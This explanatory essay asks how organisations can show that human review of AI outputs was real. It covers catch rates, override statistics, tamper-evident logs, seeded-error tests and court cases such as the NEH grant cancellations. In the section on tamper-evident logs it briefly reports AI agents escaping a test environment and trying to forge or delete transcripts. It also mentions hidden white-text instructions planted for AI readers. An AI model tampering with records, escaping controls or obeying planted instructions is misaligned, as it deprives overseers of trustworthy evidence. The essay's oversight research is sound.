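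In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged the finished work of a web-browsing agent. They recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between the two designs. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify independently.

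Finally, reviewers can lose the skill that review depends on. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which experienced endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) became worse at detecting adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, after routine exposure to AI. The study did not test whether they could catch an AI's mistakes, and other changes over the same period might have contributed to the decline. Still, a doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas is less likely to notice one that the software has missed.

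Bauer distinguishes this from the finding by Bastani and colleagues (2025) that unguarded AI assistance impairs learning in novices. The first problem weakens current reviewers, and the second affects their successors. A licence or training certificate would not show either problem, and a catch rate measured when a system was introduced could be out of date a few years later.

### Where review has worked

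Human reviewers sometimes catch most of a machine's errors. *For the record*, a review of tools that draft medical notes from recorded consultations, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The conditions were favourable because errors were common and a clinician who was present at a consultation can compare the draft with their memory of it. Omissions remained hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

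Gaube and colleagues argue that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, whether the reviewer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A reviewer who reliably catches garbled notes may therefore still miss a fluent but wrong diagnosis.

The common recommendation that reviewers form their own judgement before seeing the AI's output has less support than its popularity suggests. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 US physicians. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who answered first scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the answer-first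 group on final diagnoses and next steps.

That result does not settle whether independent judgement helps people resist errors. The AI in the trial scored around 90% on its own, so physicians who relied on it usually benefited. A test of review would need to examine the cases where the AI was wrong separately. Agreement between a physician and an AI also means less if the AI has already seen the physician's answer. In a sample of the trial's cases where the physician answered first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

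The case for giving reviewers better information is stronger. Most of the improvement that Hossain and colleagues measured came from showing people facts that the conventional prompt left out. Changing only how information is presented may help less. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants found errors faster with a redesigned interface, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than before.

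Another approach directs reviewers' attention to the doubtful cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a form of this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

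This supports selective referral, in which software handles routine cases and sends suspicious ones to a person, but only indirectly, because the physicians still handled every case. The method also depends on the accuracy of the warning system. If the models that set the traffic light make the same mistake as the model they are rating, the light will be green for a wrong answer, which may reassure the reviewer.

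Feedback may help too. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions performed. Practice could explain some of that gain. Participants' confidence did not become noticeably more accurate.

For some tasks, a person adds little to a good automated check. In Anthropic's test, the testers stopped only six dangerous commands that the software had allowed. Requiring both the software and a tester to approve every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

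### Two firms that review every output

Suppose two firms each use an AI system that produces 10,000 outputs a year, of which 1%, or 100, are wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors at the first firm and 10% at the second, 20 errors remain at the first and 90 at the second, although both firms can truthfully say that a person reviewed every output.

The number of errors left after review is the number of outputs times the AI's error rate times the share of errors that reviewers miss. A third firm with equally poor reviewers but a more accurate system could therefore end up with fewer errors than the first.

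| Firm | AI error rate | Wrong outputs | Catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Second | 1% | 100 | 10% | 90 |
| Third | 0.2% | 20 | 10% | 18 |

This calculation assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output. If the first firm's reviewers wrongly changed just 1% of the 9,900 correct outputs, they would add 99 errors, for a total of 119, which is more than the firm would have had without any review. When errors are rare, even a small rate of false alarms matters. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the volunteers with the best interface rejected about 14% of legitimate requests. At the first firm, the same rates would mean about 1,400 needless rejections to catch 76 errors. Reviewers who expected few errors would probably reject fewer outputs but also catch fewer errors. Whether a needless rejection causes harm or only delay depends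 on the decision.

The override rate does not reliably show which firm's reviewers catch more errors. The first firm's rate is 0.8% if its reviewers change only the 80 wrong outputs they catch. The second firm's rate is 1.09% if its reviewers catch ten errors and wrongly change 99 correct outputs, so the worse reviewers have the higher override rate.

An outsider who knows only that a person approved each output can infer that someone had a chance to intervene. If the reviewer was competent and looked at the output, obvious errors are also less likely to remain, since participants in the programming experiment readily dealt with failures that the checks made visible. But the outsider cannot tell whether 20 or 90 errors remain, and those that do are likely to be plausible ones that the affected person will also find hard to spot. To estimate the remaining risk, the outsider would need the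 AI's error rate and those reviewers' catch and false-alarm rates on that kind of work.

A low catch rate does not prove that the review was nominal. In the programming experiment, many people who missed defects had run tests or questioned the agent, and believed they had done the job properly. The second firm's reviewers may be equally conscientious.

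## How can anyone show that a review was real?

Evidence of review ranges from a name on a form, which shows almost nothing about the reviewer's judgement, to seeded errors, which test directly whether the reviewer catches planted mistakes. Most of the weaker kinds of evidence can show that a review was nominal but not that it was real. Organisations that want stronger proof have little agreed practice to follow. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for large language models and found no shared metrics. Most of the mechanisms proposed were supported by argument rather than measurement.

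### Making the claim checkable

An auditor could not check the claim "A person approves every external email" as it stands, even though it sounds precise. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that an organisation must first specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would show whether the claim is true and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

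In Zhao's constructed example, a firm's AI agent summarises documents and emails them. The reworded claim is that before the agent sent any email with an attachment outside the firm in March, a signed-in person had approved a permission that covered the email and named its recipient and the exact file. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway each keep their own log.

This claim is much easier to disprove than to support. One delivered email without a matching permission contradicts it, if the permission log is complete. To support it, the auditor needs evidence about every email. If the server's log for one hour is lost, the auditor should call that hour's emails undecidable, because the lost log may have contained their permissions.

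According to Zhao, even with all three logs intact, they cannot show what the approver understood. Such records can establish that a review occurred, but its quality needs a separate claim, for instance that reviewers catch at least 80% of deliberately planted errors of a given kind.

### Names and times

A sign-off by login, click or signature shows that someone's account approved the output, and it gives an investigator someone to question. However, another person could have used the reviewer's password, or a script could have clicked for the reviewer.

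The signature may also be false. In *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back*, Hopkins describes AI-generated court transcripts that carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, although she had neither transcribed nor certified them. Opposing counsel exposed them by contacting the transcriber and obtaining an independent transcript, which differed in 39 places.

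A reviewer can approve one version of a document while a different version gets used. Hopkins, who works in the UK public sector, cites a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI draft and prepared a corrected version. But the uncorrected draft reached the court. Hopkins therefore wants each approval tied to a specific version, so that any later change is visible.

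Timestamps show how long a case was open. A very short time can rule out that the reviewer read the file, since nobody can read a long medical history in five seconds. This is why review times at the US health insurer Cigna matter in litigation. But the time a real review needs depends on the task. In a simulated airport X-ray test described by CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, screeners had 12 seconds to decide on each image. If a benefits officer spent a similar time on a thick file, that would be strong evidence that the officer had not read it.

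Long intervals prove less than short ones. The reviewer may have left the case open during lunch, and staff can wait out any minimum time that managers set. Even when reviewers do spend longer looking, they may not catch more errors. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite earlier research in which making people search longer did not reduce the number of targets they missed in a difficult visual task.

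Time records are more useful for checking working conditions. Under EU aviation rules quoted by CASRA, screeners should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch and then stop for at least ten. An inspector can check compliance from timestamps alone. A deployer could set similar limits for people who review AI outputs and let an outsider check the logs against those limits.

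### Opened files and watched eyes

Software can also log which documents a reviewer opened, which pages they reached and which sources they looked up. If the fact that exposes an error is on page 30 and the reviewer never went past page 2, they cannot have used it.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests that the quality of a review can depend heavily on how much the reviewer looks up, although it tested an AI reviewer rather than people. The reviewer checked draft financial briefs, some with a planted wrong figure, and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. In one experiment, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. When researchers told it that 3% of drafts contained errors, although 30% did, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. All the measurable harm came from the reviewer looking up less rather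 than misreading what it found.

Reviewers can make mistakes even with the right page in front of them. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians sometimes gave up a correct answer because they thought a cited source supported the AI. An access log would have made those decisions look diligent. A reviewer may also not see everything in a file that software reads. Hopkins mentions a litigant who hid instructions to AI systems in white text on a white background. The trick failed because the court was not using AI to decide the filing, but a log showing that a person had opened the document would not have revealed the hidden text.

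A camera gets closer to measuring attention. Driver-monitoring systems track the direction of the driver's eyes or head and warn drivers who look away from the road for too long. EU rules have required a distraction warning in new car models since July 2024. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes recording airport screeners' eye movements to learn how, when and why they make errors. The same equipment could show that a reviewer never looked at the part of the screen with the crucial fact.

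Gaze is still only a proxy, because a person can look at a sentence without taking it in. The comparison with driving is also weak, because a driver has to watch the road almost continuously, while a reviewer may look away to think, consult a textbook or ask a colleague. A system that treats looking away as inattention would encourage reviewers to stare at the screen.

Staff have good reasons to object to constant filming. It can reveal fatigue, illness and private conversations, and managers may use it for purposes unrelated to review. A deployer should have strong evidence that gaze data predicts the catch rate before collecting it. Occasional tests of whether reviewers find errors are less intrusive and measure the catch rate directly.

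### Written reasons

Many systems ask for a reason only when the reviewer disagrees with the AI. Kovrr points out that this makes approving easier than disagreeing, and recommends asking for a short reason in both cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends this, along with auditing a sample of the approvals. Kasneci and Kasneci want the reviewer to complete the justification in their own words.

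A specific reason for a decision can show that the reviewer knew a fact about the case. A reason that contradicts the file, or the same phrase on 40 consecutive cases, suggests that the reviewer did not engage with the file. However, software can draft a specific reason as easily as a refusal letter. Writing a reason for every case also takes time that the reviewer could spend on the evidence.

A judgement recorded before the reviewer sees the AI's answer is better evidence that the review was real. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes tracking the share of decisions with such a record and how often the reviewer's answer differs from the AI's. Everett and colleagues found no clear gain in accuracy when physicians answered first. The order still matters as proof, because if the system locks the reviewer's answer before it displays the AI's, an outsider knows that the reviewer did not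 copy that output. The reviewer could still guess carelessly or take an answer from another chatbot. Reviewers must also do the task from scratch, which may remove much of the time saving that justified using the AI.

### What an override rate can show

The override rate is easy to calculate, and a rate of zero looks suspicious. According to Kovrr, it means either a perfect model or an absent reviewer, and an absent reviewer is more common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* goes further and claims that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". Whether that conclusion is fair depends on how many errors the operator is likely to have encountered.

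Suppose an AI system is wrong in 2% of cases and a reviewer catches half of its errors. Each case then has a 1% chance (0.02 × 0.5) of leading to a justified override. If the cases are independent, the chance of no justified overrides in 500 cases is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. An outsider who knows the error rate can reasonably conclude that a reviewer who made no justified overrides in 500 cases is catching far fewer than half of the errors.

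If the AI improves and is wrong in only 0.1% of cases, the chance of a justified override falls to 0.05% per case, and the chance of none in 500 cases rises to about 78%. The same reviewer, working just as carefully, will usually have no justified overrides to offer as evidence of the review.

| AI error rate | No justified override in 500 cases, if the reviewer catches 50% of errors | The same, if the reviewer catches 10% | Cases needed to bring the 50% reviewer's chance down to 0.7% |
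|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 37% | 500 |
| 0.5% | 29% | 78% | about 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 78% | 95% | about 10,000 |

An outsider might initially think it equally likely that a reviewer catches half of the AI's errors or approves everything. After 500 cases without a justified override, the probability that the reviewer catches half of the errors falls from 50% to about 0.7% if the AI errs in 2% of cases, but only to 44% if it errs in 0.1%. Override rates therefore become less informative as AI improves, and the verdict in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* is too harsh for accurate systems unless the record is very long.

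The calculation also depends on knowing which overrides were justified. Someone has to establish the right answer later, and for a refused loan or a rejected job applicant there may never be one. Without those answers, an organisation can only report its total overrides, which are easy to inflate. If managers expect reviewers to override at least 1% of outputs, a reviewer with 500 cases can reject five at random. With an AI error rate of 2%, there is a 90% chance that all five were correct, in which case the reviewer has met the target without catching any errors.

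Kovrr suggests several additional measures, including the accuracy of overrides, the trend over time and the spread between reviewers. These help, but they need context. A falling override rate may mean that reviewers have become complacent or that the developer has fixed the software. If the system assigns cases at random, a wide spread shows that reviewers apply different standards, but not whose standard is right. Kovrr considers a very low override rate combined with very short review times the clearest sign that a control has stopped working. When the system is highly accurate, even careful reviewers will rarely override it, so the short review times are the main evidence.

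### How a tamper-evident log works

All the records described so far are only as reliable as the system that stores them. After an accident, an organisation might be tempted to add a missing approval or lengthen a recorded review time. AI agents can also try to tamper with records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment. The investigation documented attempts by agents to forge, edit or delete transcripts.

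A cryptographic hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string, or hash, that acts as its fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and it should be practically impossible to find other data that produce the same hash. A log of human reviews could use hashes as follows:

1. When a reviewer decides a case, the software writes a record in a fixed format. It might contain the case number, the reviewer's identity, the decision, the time and a hash of the exact output they approved. The format must be fixed because even an extra space would change the hash.
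2. The software joins the record to the hash of the previous record and hashes the two together. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging AI agents' actions, writes this as h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ r(i)), where r(i) is the new record, h(i−1) is the previous hash, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to".
3. The software repeats this for every case, so each hash depends on all the records before it.
4. At regular intervals, the organisation deposits the latest hash with someone it does not control, such as a timestamping service, an auditor or a public ledger.
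5. An auditor later recalculates the whole chain from the first record and compares the result with the deposited hash.

Suppose a manager changes the time spent on case 101 from four seconds to four minutes. The hash of record 101 changes, so it no longer matches the value that went into record 102, and the auditor finds the mismatch. A manager who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, but the final one would then differ from the deposited copy. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a similar chain, states that only an outside copy can expose a complete rewrite.

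The deposit also shows that the records existed by a certain date. If an organisation deposited the chain's hash in April, it cannot respond to a lawsuit in June by creating a detailed approval for March and adding it to the chain. Hashes address the Florida lawyer's problem too. If the approval includes a hash of the corrected draft, anyone can hash the document the court received and see that it does not match.

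Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, because the outsider receives only hashes while the medical or financial files stay with the organisation. *aiAuthZ* also describes how an operator can erase old personal data without breaking the chain, which contains hashes of the data rather than the data themselves.

None of this shows that anyone paid attention. If a reviewer clicks "approve" without reading, the log will contain an authentic, accurately dated and unalterable record of that click. A hash chain shows that the record has not changed since the software wrote it, which makes other evidence more trustworthy but is not evidence of the quality of the review.

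It also does not show that the record was true or complete when it was written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on software that runs AI agents and logs their actions. They made one such program write 28 false records, leaving out the model's reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The program's own hash chain verified all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that its tamper-evident log does not guarantee completeness. *Mandato* says that auditors can verify completeness as well as integrity, but they can do so only for actions that reached the log.

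Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues gave 115 altered records to human annotators, with three annotators per record, and the majority noticed the alteration in 37% of them. They also wrongly called 10% of the clean records altered. Comparing the program's log with a second log that the program did not control worked much better. In one set of runs, this comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program.

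For human review, the second log might come from the mail gateway, the payment system or the hospital's patient records. If an auditor finds 1,000 refusal letters in the post room's system but only 940 review records, the auditor should ask about the other 60 letters. The logs should also identify what the person approved. According to Zhao, one draft internet standard for AI agents lists minimum audit fields that include the requested action but omit details such as the recipient. A record of approval to "send email" would satisfy that list without identifying who received the message. International and European standards on AI logging were close to completion in September 2026.

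### A second reviewer

Judgement is harder to fake if another person has to reach the same answer independently. Breast cancer screening works this way in several countries. Chen and Howe explain that at Breast Screen Victoria in Australia, two radiologists examine each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree.

Two independent readings can also be used to estimate the catch rate without planting errors. Suppose a second reviewer finds 30 errors in a batch, and the first reviewer had already caught 24 of them. The first reviewer's catch rate on those errors is 24 out of 30, or 80%. If the first reviewer caught 40 errors in all, the batch probably contained about 50, because 40 is 80% of 50.

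This works only if the two people tend to miss different errors. Chen and Howe cite research on visual search in which, when one person missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too. The calculation leaves out errors that both reviewers miss, so it overrates the first reviewer. Two people who see the same persuasive AI answer will probably share even more mistakes. The second reviewer should therefore not see the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision before recording their own.

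Agreement between reviewers is ambiguous for the same reason. If two clinicians both confirm 99% of an AI's refusals, they may both be careful or both be approving without checking. A second reviewer who knows the first approved the case may also feel less need to check it.

Reviewing every case twice roughly doubles the cost, which few deployers will accept for routine work. Rereading a random sample costs less, and it works as a check if reviewers don't know in advance which cases it will include. But if the AI makes errors in 0.1% of cases, a sample of 1,000 would contain one error on average. Sampling can therefore reveal careless review of common problems, but it would take a very long time to measure how often reviewers catch rare ones.

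### Planted threats at airports

When real errors are rare, a tester can plant known errors, called seeded errors, and check whether the reviewer catches them. Airports have used this method for years. Real bombs hardly ever pass through an X-ray machine, so a screener's ordinary record is almost no evidence of their ability to find one. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it.

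*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets requirements for these systems. Under the version in force in the UK in January 2023, screeners must get no warning that a test image is coming. They log in with a unique identifier, and after they respond, a message shows whether there was a test image. The system must be able to store each person's results for at least 12 months. Only authorised people may manage it, and the authorities must check that the images are realistic and up to date. Systems that instead show a prepared image of an entire bag should avoid showing a screener the same image twice within 12 months.

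Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate on projected threats must retrain and pass a test before they can return to work. Screeners at the airport they studied detected 88% of the projected threats on average, and earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%.

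Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that these figures probably overstate how well screeners would find real threats, because some test images are easy to recognise. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images, and the screeners judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those in which the software had placed the threat in a bag. The hit rate is still useful for comparing screeners, since those who did better on projected threats also did better in a separate certification test.

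US experience shows that it also matters who runs the test. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that airports had not submitted complete threat image results to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in any year from 2009 to 2014. The TSA also sent role players through checkpoints with prohibited items. Tests by an independent contractor indicated that the TSA figures that GAO had examined were probably too high. An organisation that tests its own reviewers has the same incentive to make the test easy, even if nobody intends to cheat.

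### How many seeded errors are enough?

A similar test can measure how well people review AI outputs. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands worked this way, and the ICO's "mystery shopping" is a related idea.

A reviewer with a true catch rate of 95% would have just under a 5% chance (0.95 to the power 59) of catching all of 59 seeded errors, and a reviewer with a lower rate would have an even smaller chance. A perfect score on such a test therefore supports a catch rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence.

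The test is demanding because a reviewer who misses even one seeded error would have to catch 92 of 93 to support the same conclusion. Lower standards require fewer seeded errors, as the table shows for perfect scores.

| Catch rate supported with 95% confidence | Seeded errors needed, all caught | Outputs needed to meet as many natural errors at a 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | about 5,000 |
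| 80% | 14 | about 14,000 |
| 90% | 29 | about 29,000 |
| 95% | 59 | about 59,000 |
| 99% | 299 | about 299,000 |

At a 0.1% error rate, a reviewer would have to review about 59,000 outputs to meet 59 natural errors, and someone would have to identify each one independently. At 50 cases a day, that would take more than five years of working days. By then the software would have changed many times, and the reviewer might have moved to another job.

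The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and resemble the AI's real errors. Fifty-nine versions of the same misplaced decimal point are closer to one test than to 59. Realistic errors are also hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten scientific papers. The first set was so basic that the models found essentially all of them. To make better ones, the developers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes, for instance by removing the sentence that explained how a key measure was calculated. A deployer could avoid some of this work by reusing its own AI's past errors, after removing personal details.

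The tester must also define what counts as a catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the assessments. They marked 44% of the errors as wrong, along with 10% of the correct assessments. The second figure matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The experts found 51% of false positives, where the AI reported something that was not there, and 40% of false negatives, where it left something out. These figures measure only detection, but at work the reviewer must also correct the output before it takes effect.

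### Objections to planting errors

Seeding errors changes the behaviour it measures. Chen and Howe cite an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed targets four times as often when targets appeared in 1% of images as when they appeared in 50%. If a deployer adds one seeded error to every 100 outputs of an AI that is wrong once in every 1,000 outputs, the reviewer meets about 11 times as many errors as before. The reviewer will probably be more alert, and the measured catch rate will be higher than it would be without the test. The deployer can honestly claim the higher rate only while the seeding continues.

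This effect could also be a benefit, but the evidence is mixed. Chen and Howe ran two laboratory experiments with student-age volunteers rather than radiologists. They compared double reading with a system in which one person examined each image, and many added images, all containing a target, raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%. In the second experiment, which used shapes resembling tumours, volunteers found more targets but also raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to report a target rather than better at recognising one. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. Other studies they cite, including one with professional baggage screeners, found that bursts of frequent targets improved the ability to tell targets from harmless images.

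A more serious objection is that seeded cases could harm real patients and customers. A false diagnosis in a hospital's queue could end up in someone's record if the reviewer approves it and the system fails to remove it. The deployer can reduce this risk by using fictitious patients or closed cases and by blocking the output automatically after the reviewer responds. This is practical where nothing happens until the reviewer acts. It is much harder where a person monitors a system that acts on its own, and a simulator is safer there. Seeded cases also delay real ones, so an overloaded emergency department may be a bad place for them.

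Testing reviewers in a separate session removes the danger, but it can only show how well they are able to review, not how well they usually do. A radiologist who knows they are being tested will probably read more carefully than at the end of a long shift.

Staff may see hidden tests as a trap. A deployer can tell them that seeded errors exist without revealing which cases contain them, as airports do, and can agree in advance who will see individual results. A client or insurer assessing the team's quality may need only the team's total. But totals can hide one very poor reviewer among several good ones, so the deployer will usually need individual results. It can use them first for training and reserve dismissal for repeated failure.

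Organisations can game the test as well, by choosing easy errors, warning the staff or reporting only their best results. If 20 reviewers each catch 94% of errors, any one of them has less than a 3% chance of catching all 59, but there is a 41% chance that at least one will. The organisation could then publish that score alone. An outside tester can prevent this by choosing the errors and the reviewers, and by fixing the pass mark beforehand, as Zhao recommends for claims in general.

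Testing reviewers with seeded errors takes significant time, but not a prohibitive amount for high-stakes work. If each case takes ten minutes, a reviewer needs about ten hours to get through 59 seeded errors, and writing the errors takes further time. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but needs 15 minutes of checking, and argues that organisations should make the time spent on checking visible. A small deployer could pool its reviewers' results or accept a lower standard, since 14 seeded errors are enough to support a catch rate of 80%.

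A court judging how a reviewer handled one patient's scan in May would need the records of that case as well as the reviewer's score from March, even if the score was perfect. The records should include which version the reviewer approved, which images they opened and how many cases they had closed that day. If the records are consistent with careful work, the score makes it more likely that the reviewer judged the scan independently. The score is little help to the reviewer if the log shows that they approved the scan in two seconds.

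## How have courts treated reviews that left little trace?

Courts have seldom had to decide whether a person really reviewed an automated decision. In one dispute over US humanities grants and another over Uber drivers' accounts, they found the human involvement empty or largely symbolic. Two US cases against the health insurers UnitedHealth and Cigna have not reached that question. Judges have decided which legal claims can continue and, in UnitedHealth's case, which documents the company must hand over, but the patients' account of how the insurers review insurance claims is still an allegation. Cases about AI-invented legal citations are simpler because the filing itself usually shows that nobody checked it properly.

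### Grants cancelled with ChatGPT

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting body, had used ChatGPT to help choose many of the grants to cancel. Scholarly associations and authors sued. On 7 May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon gave them summary judgment, which a US court can grant without a trial if the important facts are not in genuine dispute.

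The government claimed that people had exercised judgement at two points. It said NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, had made the final decisions, and the cancellation letters carried his name. Justin Fox, the DOGE employee who used ChatGPT, testified that its answers were only an "intermediary step".

The evidence showed that Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked whether it related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He required a yes or no with a brief explanation, in less than 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know what definition ChatGPT was applying. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications, and neither had experience running grants or judging humanities projects. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, a museum display about whaling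 and the digitisation of old Boston Pops concert tapes. Fox copied its answers into the lists of grants to cancel.

McMahon found "not a scintilla of evidence" that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's reasons. Neither Fox nor the government could name a case in which Fox had read a reason, disagreed with it and kept the grant. A reviewer of a very accurate system may have little to override, but these errors were easy to find. McDonald agreed under oath that several of the reasons lawyers showed him did not make sense. The court counted 1,057 grants that DOGE had flagged and cancelled in this way. If only 2% of those flags, or 21, had been wrong, a reviewer with an even chance of catching each error would have had about one chance in two million of missing them all.

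McDonald objected to some of the cancellations. In an email of 1 April he asked DOGE to spare any project whose stated reason showed no link to DEI, but he added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Nobody had told him that ChatGPT had written the reasons. DOGE staff drafted the letters, sent them from outside NEH's email system and put his signature on them, which McMahon called "a fig leaf". McDonald had the legal authority to decide, but the real power lay with people who did not review the output.

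McMahon held that the cancellations were unlawful because they breached the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection and because DOGE had no authority to make them, not because review was missing. Review mattered because the government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" and that DOGE had adopted ChatGPT's reasons wholesale. Fox had also defended some of ChatGPT's answers in his testimony, including its classification of a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. A careful reviewer who applied the same test would have spared the whaling museum, but the remaining cancellations would still have been unconstitutional.

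The law firm Sidley reads the case as a warning that nominal human involvement may offer an organisation only limited protection. The warning is sensible, but the case is a limited guide for private companies, which generally have no constitutional duty to be neutral between viewpoints. McMahon also declined to decide the plaintiffs' claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the US law that requires agencies to give reasoned explanations. Those claims would have raised more directly whether an agency must think for itself before adopting an AI's answer.

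The government initially left out the evidence about ChatGPT, producing 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, none of which mentioned AI. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a history of the case, McMahon ordered the government in December 2025 to produce internal DOGE material and make officials available for questioning. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and in February 2026 she ordered it to release another 96 that it had withheld as privileged. She concluded that the government had not searched for documents in good faith.

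The new evidence changed the result on one claim, that DOGE exceeded its authority. In July 2025, before discovery, McMahon had held that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to prove it. They won on it in 2026, largely because of the emails, the spreadsheets and the testimony about who had made the decisions.

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the cancellations but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026. On its case page, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the advocacy group Constitutional Accountability Center describes the appeal as under consideration. The plaintiffs have a separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

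### Uber's two reviewers

Uber used software to detect possible fraud by its drivers, and it deactivated the accounts of several drivers in the UK and Portugal. The drivers went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, and argued that the deactivations were solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber answered that specialists in Kraków investigated the software's warnings, and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated an account. The district court accepted this in 2021.

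The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It found that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the Kraków staff had, and the staff had not heard the drivers' side before deciding. Uber therefore had to give drivers information about the logic behind the decisions. In October 2023, the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had not fully complied in two drivers' cases.

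Uber required two reviewers to agree, which on paper is a stronger safeguard than most deployers offer. But the Court of Appeal had no evidence that either reviewer exercised independent judgement, and it did not accept the two approvals as a substitute for that evidence. The court did not need to find that the staff in Kraków had approved cases without reading them, because Uber relied on the review and only Uber had the information that could have shown what its staff did.

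In the NEH case, by contrast, the plaintiffs could point to prompts, emails and sworn testimony. They might have struggled to prove the same facts if Fox had deleted his spreadsheets. The Uber ruling is more useful to people without such records, at least where the law requires the organisation to substantiate its claim that a person was involved.

### UnitedHealth's promise of physicians

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which provide Medicare cover through a private insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In 2023, the estate of Gene Lokken sued, along with other patients or their families. They allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to cut off payment for care that patients still needed.

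UnitedHealth has called the allegation false in court filings, and it says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. No court has yet decided who is right.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue because of what UnitedHealth had told its customers. Its coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court could therefore consider whether the company had done what it said it would, without having to decide whether Medicare's rules entitled a patient to care.

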